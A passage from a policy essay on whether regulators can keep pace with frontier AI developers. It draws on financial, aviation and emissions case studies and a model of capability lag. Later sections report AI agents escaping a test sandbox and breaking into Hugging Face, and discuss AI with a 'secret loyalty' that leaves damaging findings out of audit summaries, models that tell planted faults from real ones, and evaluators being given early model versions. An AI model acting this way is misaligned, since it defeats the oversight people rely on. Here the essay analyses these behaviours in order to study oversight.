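Ball's bargain also gives up some of the authority that the last argument depends on. A developer certified by a private body is protected from many lawsuits. If that body can't keep up with the developer's AI, victims lose a remedy that might have worked even if nobody understood the AI, at least until the government notices and revokes the body's licence.

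Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulators who can revoke a company's licence, and Hadfield and Ball rely on a government that can shut down a private regulator. If a firm with superintelligent AI could ignore such an order, or keep the government from seeing any reason to give one, their proposals would be much weaker, and so would the argument from authority.

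## Did firms' own ignorance limit past gaps, and did regulators catch up?

The argument from superintelligence starts with two historical claims, that staff knowledge limited a past firm's lead (premise 1) and that regulators could catch up by hiring similar people (premise 2). Both can be tested against official inquiries into a bank, an aircraft maker, a carmaker, a stock-market crash and the taxation of partnerships. Most of those inquiries began because something had gone wrong, so they tend to miss agencies that kept up. They are therefore better evidence of how regulators fall behind than of how often they do.

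### Firms that misjudged their own risks

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The trades came from a London desk in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (March 2013) that the desk's net position grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

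The bank did not know how dangerous this was. One of its main measures was *value at risk*, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit on that measure. At the end of the month the bank switched to a new model, and the office's value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. Staff ran the new model on spreadsheets and copied in data by hand, and JPMorgan's own task force later found an arithmetic error. The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so the swings probably looked half as large as they were.

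JPMorgan also ignored a better estimate. A second model implied that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to its actual loss, but the office's senior risk officer wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage".

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, knew even less. According to the subcommittee, the bank left the portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC. The bank's investment office also overstated the value of its holdings, which hid more than $660 million of losses for several months. The OCC learned how large the trades were from press reports in April 2012. It could have asked about them sooner, because reports it did receive showed the investment office breaking its risk limits.

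This was mostly an information gap, and the bank's secrecy widened it. But even if the bank had disclosed everything early in 2012, the OCC would not have learned how risky the portfolio was, because the bank's own managers believed the wrong estimate. At best, an examiner would have seen two estimates that were hard to reconcile and asked why they differed.

Boeing was wrong about how pilots would behave. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard, and less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

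On both flights, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within about four seconds. After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee listed faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the causes of the crashes, Business Jet Traveler reported.

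Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. According to the committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the company withheld crucial information from the agency "in several critical instances", and adds that Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots.

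The FAA authorised some of Boeing's own engineers to approve parts of the design on its behalf, so the agency didn't need to employ enough engineers to do everything itself. Von Knebel criticises this self-certification arrangement. The engineers answered to the FAA for that work, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 internal survey that the House Transportation Committee cites, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

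The FAA therefore had access to people who understood the aircraft, though many of them worked for the company under inspection. It also had its own specialists, but its managers overruled them in some disputes with Boeing over other design questions. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

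The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary had also defended the delegation system in January 2020. There is less room for dispute about the pilots, because the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, had already criticised Boeing's assumptions about them in September 2019.

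### A deception that road tests exposed

Volkswagen's engineers knew that their diesel cars broke American pollution limits, and they wrote software to hide it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company fitted the software to 2.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, and these cars emitted up to 40 times more pollution than the standards allow.

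The official test was easy to recognise. A car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel stays still. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of what the software monitored, which included steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. The car ran its pollution controls in full only when these matched the test.

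The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels on American roads, using portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The 2014 study found that the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel could comply and made faulty instruments an unlikely explanation for the Volkswagen results.

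The researchers measured how much nitrogen oxide the cars emitted, because that was what the law limited. They did not find Volkswagen's software and did not need to understand it. Volkswagen knew far more about its engines than any outsider, but it had used that knowledge to control emissions under laboratory conditions. Once someone measured emissions on an ordinary road, the company's expertise could help it pass only by making the cars cleaner on ordinary roads, which was the purpose of the law.

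The road test worked because the harm was pollution from the tailpipe, which anyone who bought or rented a car could measure. The software also could not tell whether a car was carrying instruments. If it could have, the road test would have failed just as the laboratory test did.

Measuring the exhaust revealed the violation but not its cause. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for months and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but later tests still found excess pollution. According to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) announcement *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, EPA and CARB demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. The agencies had leverage by then because they could refuse to approve its 2016 models. EPA issued its notice on 18 September 2015, about 16 months after the university's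 study came out.

EPA could have run the same road tests years earlier. It checked only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own programme, and neither those checks nor manufacturers' checks on cars already in use had found the problem. A week after the notice, the agency announced that it would start screening for such software.

### Half an hour that took months to explain

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered, mostly within about half an hour. The Dow Jones industrial average fell by nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Nobody understood the crash as it happened, including the firms whose computers were trading. Of the five cases, it is the closest precedent for a gap beyond human scale.

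The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated the crash and blamed it mainly on one large sale. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, for about $4.1 billion in some 20 minutes. The algorithm sold in proportion to trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The same seller had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts when people did part of the trading.

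High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts, and then their programs began selling them rapidly to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

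Each firm knew its own orders but could not see how its programs were interacting with other firms' programs. A regulator who had called every trading desk that afternoon would have found nobody who could explain what was happening across the market.

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists a preliminary report on 18 May and the full findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. That joint report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom American authorities charged in April 2015 with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

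The SEC acted within about five weeks, before it had an explanation. In June 2010 it approved rules to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes.

Getting better records took much longer. The investigators had to piece the crash together from the separate records of many exchanges and brokers, so 20 days after the crash the SEC proposed a *consolidated audit trail*, a single database of every order. SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) sets out the requirements and the early dates. Exchanges and brokers must report each quote and order in US-listed shares and options, timed to the millisecond or finer, in a form that lets regulators follow an order from origin to execution. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved a plan for building the database in November 2016. The exchanges chose a contractor in January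 2017 and replaced it two years later.

Brokers began reporting on 22 June 2020, according to IFLR's *PRIMER* (2020), which gave July 2021 as the expected date for full operation. The system missed that date. According to *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)*, a page by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, the transaction database was fully implemented in December 2021, with a second database, of customers, still to come. The transaction database alone therefore took more than nine years from the order and more than eleven from the crash. In September 2023 one SEC commissioner was still urging that the system "is completed", in remarks quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Revised CAT Funding Model*.

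The SEC then began to cut back the data collected, dropping the requirement to report customers' names, addresses and dates of birth in January 2026, according to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2026). The order also shows how quickly the market outgrew the plan. In 2016 the SEC expected the central database to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the original budget for 2025 was about $249 million. The number of events the database took in rose from 109 trillion in 2022 to 154 trillion in 2024.

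In April 2026 the SEC asked whether it needed the audit trail at all, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. By November it had decided that it did. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC now proposes to run the system itself, because shared ownership by 29 exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies has made it hard to administer. The SEC had given the job to organisations it regulates, and they and others then spent years arguing over cost, privacy and control. Little of the delay came from a lack of people able to build the database.

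A finished audit trail would help regulators explain the next flash crash sooner, but it would not let them watch the crash as it happened, because firms have until 8 a.m. the following day to report.

The flash crash is a limited precedent for superintelligence because each step of the trading was simple, though too fast for people to follow. People had written the algorithms, and investigators could work through the trades at their own pace once they had the records. The regulators lacked speed and data, so in Rost's terms the trading was opaque rather than incomprehensible.

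### A gap that stayed open

Each of these gaps would have closed sooner if regulators had always matched a firm's expertise as soon as they could hire it. American partnerships show how long a gap can last when both sides employ ordinary professionals.

A partnership files a tax return, but its partners usually pay the income tax, each on a share of the profits. Those partners may themselves be partnerships, so an auditor may have to trace income through many layers to find out who owes what. Accountants and lawyers design these structures, and others in their professions could follow them.

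The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Tax Enforcement* (July 2023). The GAO defined large partnerships as those with at least 100 partners and more than $100 million in assets. There were over 20,000 in 2019, almost 600% more than in 2002. The share the IRS audited had fallen since 2007 to less than 0.5%.

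More than 80% of the partnership audits for tax years 2010 to 2018 led to no change in the return, twice the rate for large corporations. That could mean that partnerships are unusually honest, that the IRS chose the wrong returns, or that its auditors could not find the errors in them. Unless the IRS can tell which explanation is right, it does not know how large the gap is between it and the partnerships.

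The problem also wasn't new. In 2014 the GAO reported that the IRS audited 0.8% of large partnerships in 2012, compared with 27.1% of large corporations. Congress changed the law in 2015 to make partnership audits easier, and in September 2023 the IRS announced audits of 75 of the largest partnerships, which it chose with the help of AI. Even if those audits go well, they will cover well under 1% of large partnerships.

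This gap arose because the IRS had too few auditors with the right training for a growing number of complicated returns, not because the partnerships had exceptional minds. No plane crash or market collapse forced Congress to deal with it, since the public loses revenue without anyone seeing it happen.

### Did staff knowledge set the limit?

In one sense premise 1 has to be true. A firm cannot deliberately exploit something that nobody working for it knows, so its staff's knowledge limits what it can do with its lead. That limit may not have mattered in practice, and one way to check is to imagine each firm with better knowledge.

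If JPMorgan had known the true risk, it would probably have reduced its position early, perhaps by selling it to someone less well informed. A better-informed Boeing would very likely have redesigned MCAS, since the crashes cost it far more than a redesign would have, and it would have been safer even with the same weak regulator. Ignorance therefore limited both companies' advantage over their regulators, but it also helped cause the harm. Volkswagen and the partnerships already knew what they needed to know. Their advantage came from hiding the facts or obscuring them with complexity, and more knowledge would have added little to it.

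A firm's ignorance also affects its regulator, since people can't report a danger they don't know about. The flash crash fits this pattern exactly, but JPMorgan and Boeing fit it less well. At JPMorgan, a risk model's estimate had pointed to the danger, but the official who saw it did not believe it. At Boeing, a test pilot's result had also pointed to the danger, but it never reached the FAA. A regulator with access to the right spreadsheet or the right pilot could have learned something that the firm's leaders had missed.

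According to the British magazine Prospect (2026), few legislators, regulators or bank directors understood the derivatives involved in the 2008 financial crisis, and almost all the expertise was inside the firms. A firm's traders can know far more than its board as well as its regulator.

Prospect contrasts those bankers with today's AI developers, who struggle to understand their own systems. In that respect, AI firms are now closer to Boeing than to Volkswagen. Superintelligent, obedient AI would remove that kind of ignorance, which could reduce or increase harm. A firm would cause fewer accidents but have more chances to exploit what it knew.

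Premise 1 therefore holds for some of these firms but not as a general account of the past. Volkswagen and the partnerships gained from secrecy, complexity and inspectors who rarely checked, and they were not near the limits of what their people could understand.

### How regulators caught up

Premise 2 is harder to defend. No regulator in the five cases closed the gap by hiring better people before the harm occurred. The table shows what first alerted the authorities and how long they then took to produce an official account.

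| Case | What raised the alarm | Time to an official account |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Press reports, April 2012 | 11 months (Senate report) |
| Boeing 737 MAX | First crash, October 2018 | About 23 months (House report) |
| Volkswagen | University road tests, May 2014 | 16 months (EPA notice) |
| Flash crash | The crash itself, May 2010 | Nearly 5 months (joint report) |
| Large partnerships | No single event | The GAO reported the gap in 2014 and 2023, and it remains open |

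The alarm always came from journalists, outside researchers or a disaster, never from routine supervision. The periods in the table leave out the time before the alarm, which for Volkswagen was more than five years of selling illegal cars. They also leave out most of the repairs, such as the audit trail.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that a regulator *able to hire* similar people could catch up, which is all the premise claims, and that the IRS lacked the money. This reply saves the premise by making it depend on a condition that was often false. It also doesn't fit the other agencies very well. The FAA had engineers who could have understood MCAS, and EPA could have paid for a road test. They lacked the facts, or a reason to look, or, in the FAA's case after the first crash, the will to act on its own estimate.

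The premise that past regulators could eventually catch up is only partly true. They usually did so late, after the delay had hurt others, and they have not yet caught up with the partnerships. But the evidence they needed was always something people could learn to read, and investigators could understand it when they finally looked. Senate staff could read JPMorgan's emails and follow its spreadsheet error, House staff could question Boeing's engineers and hear from whistleblowers, and regulators could reconstruct a market crash a fraction of a second at a time.

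## Would a firm's lead over its regulator last and widen?

Step 5 of the argument is that a firm's lead over its regulator would last and widen. That depends on how late the regulator gets each advance and how soon the next one follows. Regulators who caught up with past firms usually did so late. Being late is a bigger problem when the industry has changed in the meantime, as the stock market did while exchanges argued over the audit trail, and AI changes faster than the stock market.

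### What a delay is worth

Suppose that the capability of a firm's best AI, on some chosen measure, doubles every $D$ months. If it starts at $C_0$, after $t$ months it has reached $C_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$. A regulator who gets the use of each model $L$ months late has what the firm had at $t - L$. The firm's capability lead, as a ratio, is therefore

$$\frac{C_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}}{C_0 \cdot 2^{(t-L)/D}} = 2^{L/D}.$$

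The time $t$ cancels, which is why a steady lag and a steady doubling time give a constant ratio.

| Calendar lag | Ratio if AI doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 4,096 |

For a given delay, halving the doubling time squares the ratio between the firm's AI and the regulator's, so a delay that matters little at one speed can matter a great deal at another. If AI doubled every month, a four-month lag would put the firm 16 times ahead. In Cotra's example, the lead is worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. With an old doubling time of four months, that lead is a factor of about 180.

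If progress stopped, the regulator would get the firm's last model $L$ months later and the gap would close, however large it had been.

Under steady exponential growth, the ratio between what the firm's AI and the regulator's AI can do stays constant, but the absolute difference grows. Suppose the firm's AI can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and the regulator's can do tasks that take four. After both double, the figures are 16 hours and 8. The firm is still ahead by a factor of two, but the difference has grown from four hours to eight.

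Which figure matters depends on what the regulator needs its AI to do. If it needs AI that can read a thousand pages of test results, it gets that AI $L$ months after the firm does, and the growing difference does no further harm. If the firm uses its AI to hide things and the regulator uses its own to find them, the regulator's task gets harder as the firm's AI improves, and the ratio is probably the better guide.

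If the regulator cannot get the leading firm's models at all and has to use a slower developer's, the lag and the ratio both grow by themselves. For example, if the two developers start level and the leader doubles every two months while the other doubles every four, then after two years the leader is 64 times ahead and the slower developer is a year behind. A regulator that always gets the leader's model after a fixed delay is much better off, because its own AI speeds up when the leader's does.

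### How fast AI has been doubling

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. With a lag of four months, the leading model's time horizon was therefore about 1.5, 1.9 or 2.6 times the lagging model's, depending on the period.

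The decimals make these figures look more precise than they are. METR had just changed its set of tasks. With the old tasks and a slightly different set of models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the updated set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest horizon in its table, was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

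The answer also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the blogger thezvi, collects results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR tested an early version in March 2026, and the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. At 80% it was under four hours, according to a commentator thezvi quotes, and at 99% it was under five minutes.

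A firm that wants to break into a computer system can have its AI try repeatedly and keep the attempt that works. An auditor can't do that, because it can't distinguish a fault the AI has missed from no fault. The same model may therefore be more useful for hiding or attacking than for checking.

Even a perfectly measured ratio of task lengths would not measure relative power. AI that can do tasks eight times as long does not give its owner eight times the money or influence over officials. As Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, many of the owner's plans would still have to wait for factories, courts and customers.

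The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend itself is misleading, because test designers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and AI does much worse on the messy work inside AI companies. He compares forecasts with OpenAI's internal data and finds that the length of task the company's AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

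He has a point about the level. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the 16 hours METR had found for Mythos in March on METR's own tasks, though the models and the tasks differ.

But OpenAI's figures suggest that, at lower success rates, the length of task its agents could complete doubled in under seven months, if the mix of tasks stayed comparable. In March they completed 23% of the tasks that take two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long (four to eight hours).

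### Where the regulator's lag comes from

An agency that could not use the leading American models could use Chinese ones instead. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so no American company could cut the agency off from those. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 independent assessments had placed leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. At a doubling time of four months, that delay would put the American systems ahead by a factor of between 1.7 and 4.

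That range probably understates how far the agency is behind, because outsiders can compare only the models they can access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that the company was using internally but had not released by early November 2026. Training finished in July for the first, in August or September for the second, and in September or October for the third. Anyone limited to Anthropic's public products was therefore up to four months behind the company's own staff, and any other delay would add to that.

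Lawmakers often don't know how large this part of the lag is. The podcast host Rob Wiblin lists questions that Congress could make company staff answer under oath, including which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training. Wiblin also thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American companies' models, which would give it fuller access to them than the US government has. This is unproven, but it illustrates how a firm can lose its lead over its rivals and still keep its lead over its regulator.

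Early access does not remove the lag if the model keeps improving after the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, examined an early version of Mythos Preview and then, in May 2026, a newer one. In the tests, the AI had to break through simulated computer networks from start to finish. thezvi reports that the newer version got through one network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI warned that later versions of the same model can change its estimates considerably.

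AISI's first findings therefore described a weaker system than the one Anthropic supplied to its partners. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but a company that wanted to mislead evaluators could give them an early version and continue training.

Agencies then have to obtain the model and learn to use it. Prabhakar and colleagues note that government procurement often moves more slowly than the technology, and that agencies need staff who can test a system before use and monitor it afterwards. Another government may also block access. When Germany sought access to Mythos in May, thezvi believed, without much confidence, that Anthropic was willing to grant it but the US government was blocking it.

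These delays add up, and the ratios they produce multiply. Suppose the firm keeps a model in-house for four months and the agency takes another eight to buy it and put it to work. At a doubling time of four months, withholding the model accounts for a factor of 2 and the agency's slowness for a factor of 4, for a combined factor of 8. In this example, a law that forced the firm to share its model on the first day would halve the ratio but still leave the firm four times ahead.

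### What public testers can spend

A poorly funded agency that has the same model as a firm on the same day can still get less out of it, and so underestimate what the firm can do. Models often do better with more computing power to work through a problem, and that costs money. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is. It said the most informative tests "may be expensive", in a briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

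The AI Security Institute (AISI) is fairly well placed. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, access to leading models before release, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It has also recruited former OpenAI and Google employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This is some evidence against premise 2's more pessimistic view of government hiring.

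The American equivalent is much smaller, although the leading companies are American. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI had about $15 million in funding for the 2026 financial year, part of it a loan from a federal technology fund, and that even a minimal version would need $26 million a year. In a budget presentation, NIST (2026) proposed raising its spending on CAISI from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

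OpenAI's own spending gives an idea of how little these sums buy. At the prices it charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 and $5.75 million. CAISI's whole budget of $15 million, salaries included, would pay for the AI that 25 median researchers use, or fewer than three of the heaviest users. (OpenAI pays less than list price for its own AI, which is another advantage it has over an agency.)

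The gap in AI use is also growing. OpenAI found that the median researcher's use rose by 62% in one month, and use at the 90th percentile rose by 105%. Some of that use may be wasteful, since a company with its own computers has little reason to ration them, but no agency's budget grows that fast.

A legislature can at least supply money. Raising CAISI's budget to Obernolte's figure would cost less than a tenth of the billion dollars that Forethought cites as an estimate for a single frontier training run. Independence may be harder to secure. In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. If those reports were right, state regulators and foreign governments would lose findings they might not be able to reproduce. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that writing the centre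 into law would give it some protection from political pressure and might help it attract staff.

AISI and CAISI test models but do not regulate companies, so their resources show only what governments know how to assemble. An agency that also had to supervise the firms would need more resources.

### Relying on the firm's own AI

Testers who cannot pay for enough AI often get it from the companies they test. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free *tokens*, the units in which companies measure AI use. METR also works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, one of the bodies that enforce the EU's AI Act. Governments therefore get some of their information about these companies from a charity that needs the companies' cooperation.

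In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to the law scholar Kevin Frazier, they worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and on $400,000 of credit from OpenAI. At October's rates, one of OpenAI's heavier users would use up that much in under 20 working days. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports Frazier's warning that only people with access to enough computing power will be able to hold AI companies to account.

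A company that supplies an investigator's AI can run it slowly, limit its use or withdraw it. In principle, it could also supply AI that secretly favours the company, which Forethought calls a "secret loyalty". This would be particularly useful to the company in an audit because the AI would not have to lie. It could read 10,000 internal messages and leave the three worst out of its summary.

METR's latest work on Anthropic shows that current practice is already close to that arrangement, although nobody has produced evidence of such a loyalty in it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave METR free tokens to study how fast Anthropic was progressing, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

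An auditor could plant known faults in the files and see whether the AI reports them, or give a sample of the same files to a rival company's model. Planted faults catch a model that is careless or indiscriminately biased, but a model that can tell planted faults from real ones will pass. A rival's model is a better check while the two models are about equally good. Once the leader's model is much better, the agency again faces the choice Cotra described.

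### Is the lead widening now?

In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company's private estimate was just under 2 and that it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both the public and private versions of the report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A regulator with only the public version would have read nothing false, but would have come away with a lower number than the company had.

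METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

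This matters for step 5, because a firm that speeds up while its regulator's lag stays the same gets further ahead. If a given rise in the index always corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024 would shrink to about 47 days, and a four-month lag would mean a ratio of about 6 instead of 2.6. The ratio would be about 3.5 with a speed-up of 1.3 and about 17 with a speed-up of 3. These numbers are only an illustration, because the index and the time horizon are different measures, but they show that the ratio depends heavily on the speed-up, which nobody can yet estimate precisely.

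Acceleration alone does not prove that a feedback loop has begun. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and seldom makes important contributions on its own. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls staff rated themselves up to 12 times as productive with the newest model, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Individual productivity gains also do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

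METR itself gives several other reasons for caution, according to Infobae, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. If the older scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration was not real.

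thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. So the best evidence that the lead is widening comes from models outsiders cannot use, and an agency that tracked only released products would notice the change late.

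Outsiders cannot properly check METR's judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the removal in remarks quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster.

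McCandlish's reason for withholding the details is serious, but it is a stronger reason to withhold them from the public and rivals than from a regulator who can keep a secret. Without the details, a regulator does not know how far it lags behind the firm or what the firm's doubling time is, so it cannot tell whether it is twice as far behind as it was a year ago.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Anthropic had made its own assessment against that threshold, and METR, reading the same data, was less sure whether the models had crossed it.

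### Could the lead last?

A lead that is widening today could stop widening. METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it learned more and is not confident of this. If any of these runs short, the doubling time will lengthen and the ratio will fall, even if the regulator does nothing.

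Falling prices also help the regulator. The economist Robin Hanson estimates on his blog Overcoming Bias that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years, with a range from threefold to thirtyfold. Prabhakar and colleagues cite a fall of more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year, which is within Hanson's range.

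An agency that can spend only a hundredth of what a firm spends on a problem could therefore afford the same answer about two years later. The wait would be about 16 months at Hanson's fastest rate and about four years at his slowest. If someone sells AI of that quality, this wait is the most that a lack of money can add to the agency's lag. The firm would still be ahead, because by then it will be using something better. At a doubling time of four months, its lead after a two-year wait would be 64-fold.

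Hanson draws a different conclusion from the same trend. As prices fall, more companies and countries can afford powerful AI, so a regulator that wants to control every system above a given level has more of them to watch. Cheap AI would reduce an agency's disadvantage against any one firm but increase the number of firms. It would do little to reduce the agency's disadvantage against a leader that kept its best models to itself, because nobody else could buy them.

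Existing measurements do not show that the lead would be permanent. It will last as long as the firm keeps progressing and the regulator keeps getting its AI late, and governments control a good part of that delay. They can shorten it by paying for more testing and buying models faster, but they cannot easily keep shortening it as AI progress speeds up. To stay within a factor of two of the firm, a regulator needs a total lag shorter than one doubling time. If Anthropic's doubling time has fallen to about 47 days, the company's models would have improved by a factor of about 3.5 in the 85 days between METR starting its study and publishing it.

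## Can a regulator check or restrain a firm it cannot understand?

If a firm's AI keeps improving and its regulator keeps getting that AI late, the regulator may spend years overseeing work it cannot follow. Whether it could still do its job depends on whether a regulator must understand a firm to restrain it, an assumption that none of the five premises contains. Economists have studied a mild form of this problem since the 1980s.

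### Regulating a firm with unknown costs

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson asked how a government should regulate a monopoly when only the monopoly knows its costs. The firm has a reason to exaggerate its costs, because the government will allow a higher price if it believes the exaggeration. Baron and Myerson assumed the government did not know the costs and worked out which offers to the firm would serve the public best.

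Suppose a project is worth 40 to the public and costs the firm either 10 or 20, with equal odds. The firm knows its cost, but the regulator knows only the odds. The regulator can make one offer, which the firm can accept or reject.

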